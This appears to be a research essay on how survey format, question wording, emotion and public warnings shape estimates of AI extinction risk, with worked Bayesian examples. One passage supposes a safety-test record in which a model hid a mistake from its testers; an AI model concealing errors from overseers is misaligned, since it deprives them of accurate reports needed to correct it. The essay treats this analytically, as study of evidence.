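People who estimate a low risk because they examined the arguments and found them weak are not making a psychological error. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book judges its central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. A reader who expects reassuring answers to all three can reasonably give a low estimate.

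*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used AI models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions guests expressed on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, argued that personal AI assistants would block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail, and that breakthroughs would spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. The study covered only what speakers said, so optimists and pessimists alike could have formed their views for other reasons and found the arguments afterwards.

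Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a stronger case for calm in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), published on the website of their AI company, Mechanize. They argue that everyday experience with AI counts against the prediction of catastrophe, and that believers protect the prediction from any test. Carlsmith shares part of this complaint. He recalls overhearing someone who would accept evidence from experience as a reason for concern, but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. He objects that if a frightening demonstration would raise someone's estimate of the risk, its absence should lower it.

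How much an estimate of danger should fall when nothing bad happens depends on what the theory of danger predicted. Scott Alexander works through a similar case in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, about the fear that sending new weapons to Ukraine would provoke a nuclear strike. If one theory gives each new weapon a 2% chance of provoking a strike, another gives it no chance, and the two theories start out equally likely, then three weapons without a strike lower the probability of the dangerous theory only from 50% to 48.5%. If a theory of AI danger predicted the same 2% chance of disaster with each new generation of AI, it would take about 109 uneventful generations to lower its probability from 50% to 10%. If it predicted a 50% chance of visible trouble each time, four uneventful generations would lower its probability to about 6%.

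## How much does the form of the question change the answer?

The way a survey asks for a probability can change the answer, sometimes by far more than a warning or a sad story does. The largest known example comes from a survey of college graduates that the Forecasting Research Institute attached to its 2022 tournament on existential risk.

### 5% or 1 in 15 million

The survey asked how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. The median was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after reading the odds of some rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike (about 1 in 300,000). A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, points out that the first median is 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues report that the same survey produced an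 almost millionfold gap for the risk from AI.

Extinction would kill everyone alive, so a person's chance of dying that way is about the same as the chance of extinction. A young person would be 15,000 times more likely to die in the extinction than from lightning if the chance of extinction were 5%, and 50 times less likely if it were 1 in 15 million. Most respondents had probably never made such a comparison.

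One possible cause of the gap is the number format. People usually see percentages used for elections and rain, where the chances are often between 5% and 95%, and "1 in X" used for lottery jackpots. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggests that some people just want to say that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and that they write very different numbers for this in the two formats. A 0.1% chance sounds low, while a 1 in 1,000 chance sounds high, although they are equal. Adding zeros to X is also easier than typing 0.00000667%.

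Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. Tversky and Kahneman showed this in 1974 by spinning a wheel of numbers before asking people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. In the extinction survey, the familiar range from 1 to 99 may have anchored the percentages, and the 300,000 from the lightning example may have anchored the other answers.

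The comparison events may also have given respondents useful information. Someone who learns the odds of dying from lightning can compare the risk of extinction with them, and a lower answer afterwards may be more considered. But presenting a list of freak accidents also implies that extinction is similarly unlikely, which the survey's designers had no evidence for.

The survey could not separate these causes, because it changed the number format and added the examples at the same time. Separating them would take four groups, one for each combination of number format and examples, and the survey covered only two.

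| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | Median 5% | Not tested |
| "1 in X" | Not tested | Median 1 in 15 million |

If the format were the whole cause, people answering "1 in X" without examples would also give tiny probabilities, whereas if the examples were the whole cause, people who read them would give tiny probabilities even when answering in percentages. Another commenter proposed a more direct test, showing one group rare events in percentages and another group common events, such as a die landing on five, as "1 in 6". Even these designs would not show whether the examples work as anchors or as information, which would require showing some respondents a large number with no bearing on risk, such as a serial number.

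The size of the gap surprised the institute. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The first commenter replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller for superforecasters and still matter enormously. A change of format that cut an expert median of 2% by a factor of 1,000 would lower it to 1 in 50,000.

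Later answers from the institute's expert panel partly support the employee. In 2026 the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow, so experts will give small fractions of a percent when they think that is the right answer. But the panel did not ask the same experts for odds, so nobody knows how much that format would change their answers.

### Four ways to ask AI researchers about extinction

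The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the recurring survey behind the widely quoted 5%, includes a test of question wording. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question. It asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

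| What respondents judged | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Long-run outcome of such machines is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The median for extinction through loss of control is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. This is puzzling, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. It resembles the Istanbul forecasters' answers about Poland, where naming a cause made an outcome seem more likely. But the effect may be smaller than it looks from the medians, because researchers tend to answer in round numbers, and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when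 a few more people choose 10%. The share who gave at least 10% rose by only four percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

Wording had a much larger effect on the survey's forecasts of AI progress. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had estimated when machines could do the work of surgeons, truck drivers and others, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking of hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Also, only the task version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues don't know which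 difference mattered.

They also asked respondents for different quantities. Some gave the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task, and others gave the probability that machines could do so within 10, 20 or 50 years. The 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. These effects matter indirectly for the extinction estimates, because experts who expect faster progress also expect more danger.

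### Does 5% mean something much smaller?

People unused to probabilities might write 5% when they mean "hardly any chance". Katja Grace responds to this worry in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. She argues that a researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally choose 0% or 1%. Many researchers answered 10% or 50%, and she finds it implausible that they also meant a minuscule chance. She adds that the 750,000-fold gap has appeared only once, as far as she knows, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable.

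Her last reason is that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. If thinking about the subject showed people that 5% was absurdly high, these researchers should give lower estimates. This is useful evidence, although people who are already worried about AI are likely to think about it more.

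The argument about whole numbers is less convincing, because it would apply equally to the college graduates. Their median in percentages was also 5%, and it is just as hard to see how someone who believed the chance was 1 in 15 million would round it up to 5%. Yet the "1 in X" format produced 1 in 15 million. Respondents may have had only a vague sense that extinction was unlikely and produced a number when asked for one, rather than rounding up a tiny probability they already held. AI researchers have better training in mathematics and know more about AI, so their answers may well be steadier, but the survey has not tested them with "1 in X".

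### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some ask respondents to assume that machines will eventually surpass people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. In his view, almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

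Dietterich is right that the question with five outcomes assumes such machines will exist. Someone who thinks they have only a 10% chance of ever existing could answer 5% while believing that the overall risk is 0.5%. But the assumption doesn't explain the 5%, because the three questions about extinction don't make it, and the two without a stated cause also had a median of 5%. Van Erven's complaint is harder to act on, since the one version that named a mechanism had the highest median.

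A subtler version of the objection is that asking about extinction makes people consider something they would otherwise have ignored. An open question avoids this. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers what one thing worried them most about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Another 4% mentioned keeping AI aligned with human values or under control.

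The two surveys' results are compatible, although O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. They also criticise Grace and colleagues for treating researchers as if they had special insight into the future. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction in some distant decade may still worry more about the misinformation spreading today. When Grace and colleagues asked which scenarios deserved concern, 86% of respondents said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern. The open question shows what comes to mind first, which is useful for setting priorities, but it doesn't show what probability respondents give to extinction.

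### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey took part. If unworried researchers were more likely to ignore the invitation, the published median would be too high.

AI Impacts tried to avoid over-representing people interested in AI risk. Its survey invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few left when they saw the questions about extinction. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about these effects only a little or very little, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

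Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as researchers in general, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the result. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, told Scientific American that senior people were probably less likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that respondents' seniority made little difference to the probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome.

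Some researchers do refuse because of their opinions. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that this might explain about 10% of refusals. Since 85% of those contacted did not respond, such people would make up about 8.5% of the total. Suppose that all of them would have put the risk at zero and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, because

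(50 − 8.5) / 91.5 ≈ 45%.

According to AI Impacts, the answer at the 45th percentile is also 5%. The calculation depends on the remaining non-respondents resembling the people who replied, and AI Impacts could compare the two groups only on traits such as gender and place of study. Still, the calculation shows that a small boycott could not have produced the headline figure.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started their survey (7,595 of the 99,516 people they invited). They analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited, so any bias from refusals could be larger than a 7.6% response rate would imply.

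AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but does not appear to have released the results. In October 2025 it promised in its FAQ to release them soon, and Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026. The most recent published figures therefore predate most of the progress that has changed the debate.

### Answer ranges

Survey designers also choose how to divide the possible answers into options, and this tends to affect the probabilities people give, an effect called partition dependence. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, who studied it in the 2000s, argued that people start by spreading their probability evenly over the listed options and then adjust too little for what they know.

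Suppose a form asks how many people the worst AI accident before 2050 will kill, and tells respondents to divide 100% among several ranges. An engineer believes there is a 3% chance of more than a million deaths. In a simple model, she gives 80% of the weight to this belief and 20% to an even split, so

her answer = 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × the even split's share.

The table shows how her answer changes with the ranges.

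| Ranges on the form | Even split's share for over a million deaths | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000; 1,000 to 1 million; over 1 million | 1/3 | 9% |
| The same, with the top range divided into three | 3/5 | 14% |
| The same, with the bottom range divided into three | 1/5 | 6% |

The engineer knows the same facts in every row, and an accident is equally frightening in each. A designer interested in catastrophes would probably divide the top range, and one interested in workplace safety would probably divide the bottom one. Each would find that people gave a higher probability to the range the designer had divided. Support theory predicts a similar result, because a finer division can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten. Partition dependence can occur without such reminders, because people already know that there are numbers between one million and one billion.

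The 2023 survey of AI researchers fits this pattern. The mean answer was 16.2% when a question asked only about extinction, and 9% when extinction was an example of one outcome among five. The second question also assumed very capable machines and counted other extremely bad outcomes, both of which should have raised the answer. Someone who split the probability evenly would give 50% to a yes-or-no question and 20% to one outcome in five. The two questions had the same median answer, though, so the form mainly affected people who gave high estimates, and the survey did not test partition dependence directly.

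In the Harvard survey and the AI Impacts poll with buttons, people ticked a single range of probabilities instead of dividing 100% among several. They therefore couldn't default to an even split, but they could still infer from the ranges which answers were normal, as they seem to have done from the low-probability buttons in the poll.

One alternative is to fix the probabilities and ask people for the quantities. The engineer would name the number of deaths that she thinks the worst accident has a 90% chance of staying below. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this format with answer ranges. With this format, the question writer doesn't have to decide how to divide the possible answers into ranges. But the survey of AI researchers used both kinds of question for its dates, and the answers differed by a factor of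 two, so the choice of format still matters.

### Asking what other panellists will say

In its first survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It then asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute announced this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

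The forum post about the panel's "major flaw" objected in November 2025 that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, for example, may go with a 90% chance that the candidate wins the election. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share she expects is

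0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%.

One expert would report about 22%, more than twice her probability. Another with the same beliefs might report the most likely share, 15%. A reader who sees only the answers can't infer what either expert believes about AI.

A co-author defended the method in the comments below the post, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, and that a panel vote will settle the matter and let the institute reward accurate answers. This is an advantage, but it made the question harder, and the institute's own summary confused the two meanings. By early December 2025 the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress.

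The post also criticised the three descriptions. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. None of the descriptions matched the view of a panellist who expected AI to stall, and the lowest option may have acted as an anchor. The report's author replied that the question asked for the best match, so slower futures belonged under "slow", and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. AI agents have since become good enough at programming that this part of the scenario no longer looks ambitious. But finding out whether the descriptions biased the 2025 answers would take a second version of the question with a different lowest option. The author said the institute was testing the panel for such effects.

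The mistake matters for catastrophe estimates because the panel later gave separate risks for slow and rapid progress. Suppose an expert puts the risk by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, ignoring the moderate case. The overall risk is 2.8% if the chance of rapid progress is 10%, and 3.7% if it is the 21.5% that came from predicting votes. Misreading the question would raise the estimate by about a third, which is small compared with the 750,000-fold gap but could easily go unnoticed.

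### Is this emotion?

The form of a question can change an estimate at least as much as any emotional influence that researchers have measured. In the Existential Risk Observatory's first study, articles and videos about extinction raised the average estimate by half. In the survey of AI researchers, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved a forecast by 69 years. An analyst who compares two groups that answered different forms of a question may mistake the effect of the form for a difference in fear.

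Unstable answers do not show that emotion influenced them. Few people have strong feelings about how many United Nations members are African, yet the number on a spun wheel changed people's estimates. People asked for a quantity they don't know rely on cues in the question, whether or not the subject frightens them. Emotion could still add to the instability. In Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment, people reacted to a 1% chance of an electric shock much as they did to a 99% chance. If 5% and 1 in 15 million feel equally dreadful, a respondent's feelings won't help them choose between the two, and the form of the question may determine the answer.

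An experimenter could test whether dread explains the gap between percentage and "1 in X" answers by asking for two unfamiliar probabilities in both formats. One would be the chance of extinction, and the other the chance of something dull, such as a particular minor asteroid getting a new official name by 2100. If the gap were as large for the asteroid, dread would not be needed to explain it. If the gap were much larger for extinction, dread would be a plausible cause, though the difference could also arise because people know less about extinction.

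### Which form is most accurate?

Nobody can check which format gives the better estimate of extinction, but researchers could test the formats on rare events with good records. They could ask how likely a randomly chosen person is to die from lightning, a bee sting or a plane crash in the next year, and compare the answers in each format with the death statistics. This would show which format works better for small probabilities in general. It might not show which works better for extinction, because people have heard of deaths from lightning and at least know that they are rare.

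*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, which sets out the Forecasting Research Institute's plans after the tournament, says that people usually ignore very unlikely events or treat their probability as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. If so, a survey about extinction would tend to produce estimates that are too high, while the same people would underestimate the risk in everyday life. The institute planned to find and test better methods for small probabilities, and its employee described the subject as very little studied.

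People's tendency to overweight small probabilities doesn't make 1 in 15 million correct. That figure covers extinction from every cause by 2100, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, so a respondent would need to be very confident that none of them will wipe out humanity. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which implies an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 13,000 over 75 years. Humans are more numerous and adaptable than other mammals, but they also face risks from their own weapons. A respondent who thought about extinction this way might reject both medians.

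AI researchers, like the insurance underwriters, may be better at ranking risks than at putting numbers on them. Someone who can't decide whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 0.01% may still be fairly sure that it is likelier than extinction by asteroid and less likely than a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19. Such comparisons would help only if the reference events were chosen carefully, since the lightning example may partly explain why the college graduates' estimates fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

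## When is fear evidence of danger?

People often become afraid because something dangerous is near, so a researcher who ignored all feelings might miss useful information. Psychologists, philosophers and legal scholars disagree about what people can learn about a risk from feelings.

### Gut feelings at the card table

Paul Slovic, who helped develop the idea of the affect heuristic, thinks feelings can be useful as well as misleading. Roeser (2007), in *Ethical intuitions about risks*, quotes his conclusion that "there is wisdom as well as error in public attitudes and perceptions". Slovic and his colleagues draw on the somatic marker hypothesis of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. Damasio proposed that after good and bad experiences with an option, people develop bodily (somatic) reactions to it that steer them away from bad options when they next choose.

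Researchers have tested the hypothesis mainly with the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay more per card but also contain larger losses, so players who stick with them lose money overall. Healthy players gradually move to the other two decks. Patients with the brain injury that seems to remove reasonable fear tend to keep choosing the losing decks.

In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues measured how much players sweated before each draw. They reported that, somewhere between the 10th and 50th cards, healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from the bad decks. On average, players could not say which decks were risky until about the 50th card. Bechara's team concluded that the body had warned the players before they knew anything. But Fernie and Tunney (2013) point out in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*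 that the difference in sweating between good and bad decks was never statistically significant.

Bechara's team had asked players only general questions, such as what they knew about the game. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more specific ones, including how much each deck paid on average, and found that players had useful knowledge much earlier. They did not measure sweating, so Fernie and Tunney tested both knowledge and sweating in 32 people. Most knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards. Until then, how much they sweated before a draw did not differ between good and bad decks.

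The patients may also have chosen poorly because they had trouble unlearning an early preference. One of the bad decks looks good at first because its large losses come late. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah shuffled the cards to remove this early advantage, patients played about as well as healthy people. Bechara and his colleagues replied that a bodily warning may enable people to unlearn a preference.

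In *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, Wright and Rakow (2023) tested this with a simpler game in which the better of two options became the worse one partway through. They ran two studies with only 36 participants each. Players in both adapted reasonably well, but sweating before a choice did not reliably predict a good choice. Wright and Rakow cite a 2019 analysis of earlier gambling studies that found a correlation of 0.22 between the strength of players' bodily reactions and how well they played. The correlation with performance was only 0.10 for the difference in reactions between good and bad decks. Detecting a correlation of 0.10 would normally take 783 people, and the largest study in that analysis had 445. Duplessis et al. (2025) read the same analysis more favourably, as showing a small to moderate influence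 in line with Damasio's hypothesis.

The gambling evidence therefore gives at best modest support to the idea that feelings detect danger before conscious thought does, and it comes from a game in which players see the result of every card. Even if Damasio is right, a bodily warning depends on earlier losses, and experts have no earlier AI catastrophe to learn from. An engineer's unease about a piece of software is closer to the card game, because she has seen many programs fail.

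### Which risks are acceptable?

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012) that people need emotions to see whether a risk is morally acceptable. Sympathy can alert them to an unfair division of risks and benefits, and indignation can alert them to a risk imposed on people without their consent. Analysts who only multiply probabilities by numbers of deaths will miss both problems.

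Roeser supports this with Slovic's finding that laypeople's estimates of a technology's annual deaths were close to those of experts, but their ratings of its riskiness differed a lot from experts' ratings, apparently because they also reflected qualities such as lack of choice. She also cites Damasio's patients, who kept their intelligence but could no longer make practical moral decisions.

Roeser considers fear a harder case because it can come from false information. She thinks factual mistakes should be corrected with facts, in a form that frightened people can take in. In slides from 2019, she says that science and statistics must inform emotions about risk, and that moral emotions must inform decisions about risk.

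*Uncertainty risk and moral emotions*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, criticizes two common ways of handling public fear, which it describes as the technocratic and populist pitfalls. Both occurred in a Dutch dispute over storing carbon dioxide underground. Experts first told worried residents of the town of Barendrecht that there was no risk. The government later moved the project to the province of Groningen, and politicians gave it up when people there objected too. Nobody found out at either stage which of the residents' concerns were justified.

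Roeser claims that fear can sometimes reflect the facts. She cites a 2007 study in which scientists worried more than the public about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, and infers that their greater knowledge caused the worry. That is plausible, but the study's title limits the finding to "some risks", and she acknowledges that enthusiasm and the need for funding can bias experts toward worrying too little.

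### Expert analysis or public values?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein worries that frightened people neglect probability. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he points to American reactions to abandoned waste dumps, a pesticide used on apples and the anthrax attacks of 2001, and argues that institutions should guard against policies based on unfounded fears. He would leave much risk regulation to experts who weigh costs against benefits. When a risk is very unlikely, he thinks officials may do best to change the subject, since even reassurance can increase alarm.

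In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), the Yale law professor Dan Kahan disputes Sunstein's account of emotion. He argues that people often use emotion to work out which attitude to a risk fits their values. After a school shooting, people with egalitarian values focus on the murdered children and worry more about guns. People with individualist values focus on the teachers who had no gun to stop the killer, and worry more about gun control. Kahan sees both reactions as rational expressions of what each group cares about. If he is right, experts who dismiss these fears as mistakes also remove citizens' values from the law.

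Kahan and his colleagues tested whether feeling substitutes for information by asking people about nanotechnology. About 80% of their participants had heard little or nothing about it, yet nearly 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Feelings had a larger influence on the judgments of people who already knew something about nanotechnology, and of people whom the researchers had given information first. If feeling were a substitute for information, it should have influenced these people less.

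The result fits poorly with the view that feeling merely fills gaps in knowledge, but it has simpler explanations than Kahan's. Informed people may have formed beliefs about the risks and then developed feelings to match. Uninformed people may have answered the questions about feeling and risk almost at random, which would weaken any link between their answers. Kahan says the study does not settle the matter.

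Kahan's theory also gives anyone who wants a probability a reason for caution. Suppose one AI researcher gives a 20% chance of catastrophe partly because she distrusts large companies, and another gives 1% partly because he prizes free enterprise. Both figures may accurately express the researchers' values, but neither would be purely an estimate of what will happen. *Fear of Democracy*, an earlier article by Kahan and others, proposes that cultural values also explain some disagreements among experts.

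Sunstein's remedy is hard to apply to AI extinction because the experts he would turn to disagree about its probability. Analysts can calculate the expected deaths from a pesticide because toxicologists have measured its effects on animals and people. In a world of eight billion people, a 5% probability of extinction would mean 400 million expected deaths, while 0.001% would mean 80,000.

### How bad, and how likely

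In a 2007 article, Roeser writes that intuition is a poor guide to the size of a risk but may be a legitimate and even unavoidable guide to whether the risk is morally acceptable. Similarly, feelings may help people grasp how bad human extinction would be without helping them judge how likely it is.

Suppose two researchers both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and then one of them has a child and finds the prospect unbearable. She may now understand something about the outcome that her colleague has missed, and she may reasonably want stricter rules. But her child's birth did not make AI systems harder to control, so her estimate should still be 1%. If she raises it to 10% and also gives more weight to the outcome, she counts the same feeling twice.

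Roeser's and Kahan's arguments are strongest on how bad an outcome is and who may impose a risk on whom, but the survey question about extinction doesn't cover either.

### Putting numbers on an alarm

Fear can still be evidence of how likely a danger is, if people feel it more often when the danger is real. The likelihood ratio measures this. Take a forecaster who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and then learns that an engineer at an AI company is alarmed. If 60% of such engineers would be alarmed in a world where the danger is real and 30% in a world where it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds become 2 to 19, so

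new estimate = 2 / (2 + 19) ≈ 9.5%.

If 60% of engineers would be alarmed whether or not the danger were real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 5%. Calm is also evidence, though people can mistake it for the arguments that lower estimates of AI risk. With the first set of figures, 40% of engineers would be calm if the danger were real and 70% if it were not, so the engineer's calm should lower the estimate from 5% to about 2.9%.

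Fear is evidence of danger to the extent that a person feels it more often when the danger is real than when it is not. How strongly they feel it matters less. Suppose the initial estimate of the probability of danger is 5%. If an anxious colleague would be alarmed 95% of the time if the danger were real and 90% of the time if it were not, their alarm raises the estimate only to 5.3%. If a colleague who is hard to frighten would be alarmed 10% of the time if the danger were real and 1% of the time if it were not, their alarm raises it to about 34%.

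Nobody has measured how often fear of AI catastrophe occurs with and without real danger, and a forecaster who is already frightened may choose figures that justify the fear. Researchers could measure these rates for smaller events, for example by checking how often an engineer's worries came before a real failure. For extinction, comparing the rates is mainly useful because it makes forecasters state how often they would be afraid if there were no danger.

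### Ten alarmed colleagues

If ten engineers are alarmed and each alarm has a likelihood ratio of 2, the ratios multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds of danger rise from 1:19 to 1,024:19, which raises the estimate from 5% to about 98%. This holds only if the alarms are independent, meaning that once we know whether the danger is real, one engineer's alarm doesn't make another's more likely.

Ten engineers alarmed by the same film count as one alarm at most. If the film were twice as likely to exist in a dangerous world as in a safe one, the estimate would rise from 5% to 9.5%. If the studio would have made it anyway, the estimate stays at 5%. Real cases usually fall between one alarm and ten. If five engineers read one internal report and five read an unrelated one, they would count as two alarms, and the estimate would be about 17%.

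The estimate also depends on whose reactions the forecaster hears. Suppose four of ten independent engineers are alarmed and six are calm. With the rates above, the forecaster should lower the estimate to about 2.8%. If a journalist quotes only the four alarmed engineers, the same forecaster could arrive at 46%.

AI researchers read the same papers, work for a few companies and often know one another, so one researcher's fear is far from independent of another's. Calm can be shared in the same way, so ten untroubled colleagues in one office may represent only one opinion.

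### The engineer and the novel

An engineer is shaken to read in the record of a safety test that the model hid a mistake from its testers. Her fear has a relevant cause, but its value as evidence depends on how often models that pose no serious danger would do the same. If the testers had told the model to finish the task no matter what, even a model that is easy to control might have hidden the mistake, and the record would be weak evidence about whether people will lose control of AI. If nothing in the test encouraged the model to hide the mistake, the record is stronger evidence.

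Suppose an expert who estimates the risk at 5% sees a record that frightens her. She decides that such a record is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, so her estimate should rise to about 14%. If she then counted her fear as further evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2, she would reach 24%. That would be double counting, because the record caused the fear and she has already allowed for the record.

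Her feeling could add to the evidence in the record if it also came from details she cannot easily put into words, such as a pattern she half recognises from years of debugging. A colleague who has only read the record would then have good reason to take her alarm seriously, but should still ask her what else she has seen, since some of it may have an innocent explanation.

A novel in which an AI system kills everyone might frighten a reader. The novelist could have written the book whether or not AI is dangerous, so the reader's fear has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence of danger. If the plot contains a route to catastrophe that the reader had never considered, that route may deserve some weight, but it would deserve the same weight if the reader had found it in a dry memo.

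### The warnings of September 2026

Public warnings from employees are harder to judge, because outsiders seldom know what caused the alarm. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios reports that his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Hubinger also wrote that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

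Anthropic was then weeks away from going public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate marketing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the technology is. Seymour (2026) made the same argument more harshly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, calling the warnings a fantasy that distracts from damage AI is already doing. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, said such stories impress investors.

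The critics are right that a warning can be weak evidence when a company gains from frightening people, because its staff may issue warnings whether or not the danger is real. If the probability of a warning is 80% in a dangerous world and 60% in a safe one, the likelihood ratio is only 1.33, and a warning raises the estimated probability of danger from 5% to about 6.6%.

A motive to exaggerate can at most make a warning worthless as evidence, which lowers the likelihood ratio to 1 and leaves the forecaster at their initial 5%. To treat the warnings as evidence of safety, a critic would have to show that companies are less likely to warn when the danger is real. That is possible, since a firm with a deadly product might hide the danger. But an executive might also believe in the danger, warn about it, and carry on because they expect a competitor to build the technology anyway.

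The timing of the share sale is also weak evidence of marketing. Axios notes that prominent people had been giving similar odds for years, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Telling the public that Anthropic has no plan for controlling its future products is unlikely to attract investors. Coxon had also left Anthropic, so he was no longer selling anything on its behalf.

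His resignation is still weaker evidence than it might seem, because the public would have heard about any employee who resigned in protest. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each with a 0.3% chance of resigning in protest if the danger is real and a 0.1% chance if it is not. A protest by one particular employee is three times as likely if the danger is real. But the chance that at least one employee protests is 95% if the danger is real and 63% if it is not, a ratio of about 1.5. News of a resignation therefore raises the estimate from 5% to only about 7%.

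In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones complains that Coxon gave little detail and no evidence, and that journalists rarely asked for any. This is the best of the criticisms, because outsiders who don't know what caused the alarm can't judge how likely it was to arise even if there was no danger. Jones goes too far in saying there is no evidence of AI improving itself. Axios reports that AI became much better at speeding up AI research over the previous year, although faster research does not by itself show that people will lose control.

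It was easy that month to count the same evidence twice. A post with 110 million views is still one person's testimony. Hinton, Amodei and Hubinger have heard many of the same arguments, so their estimates don't count as three separate warnings, and a forecaster who had already taken the older estimates into account should barely change their own on hearing a similar one. Some warnings were also conditional. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it "without more robust alignment", meaning better ways to make AI systems do what people intend. Someone who expects companies to find those methods first can accept his statement and still give a low estimate.

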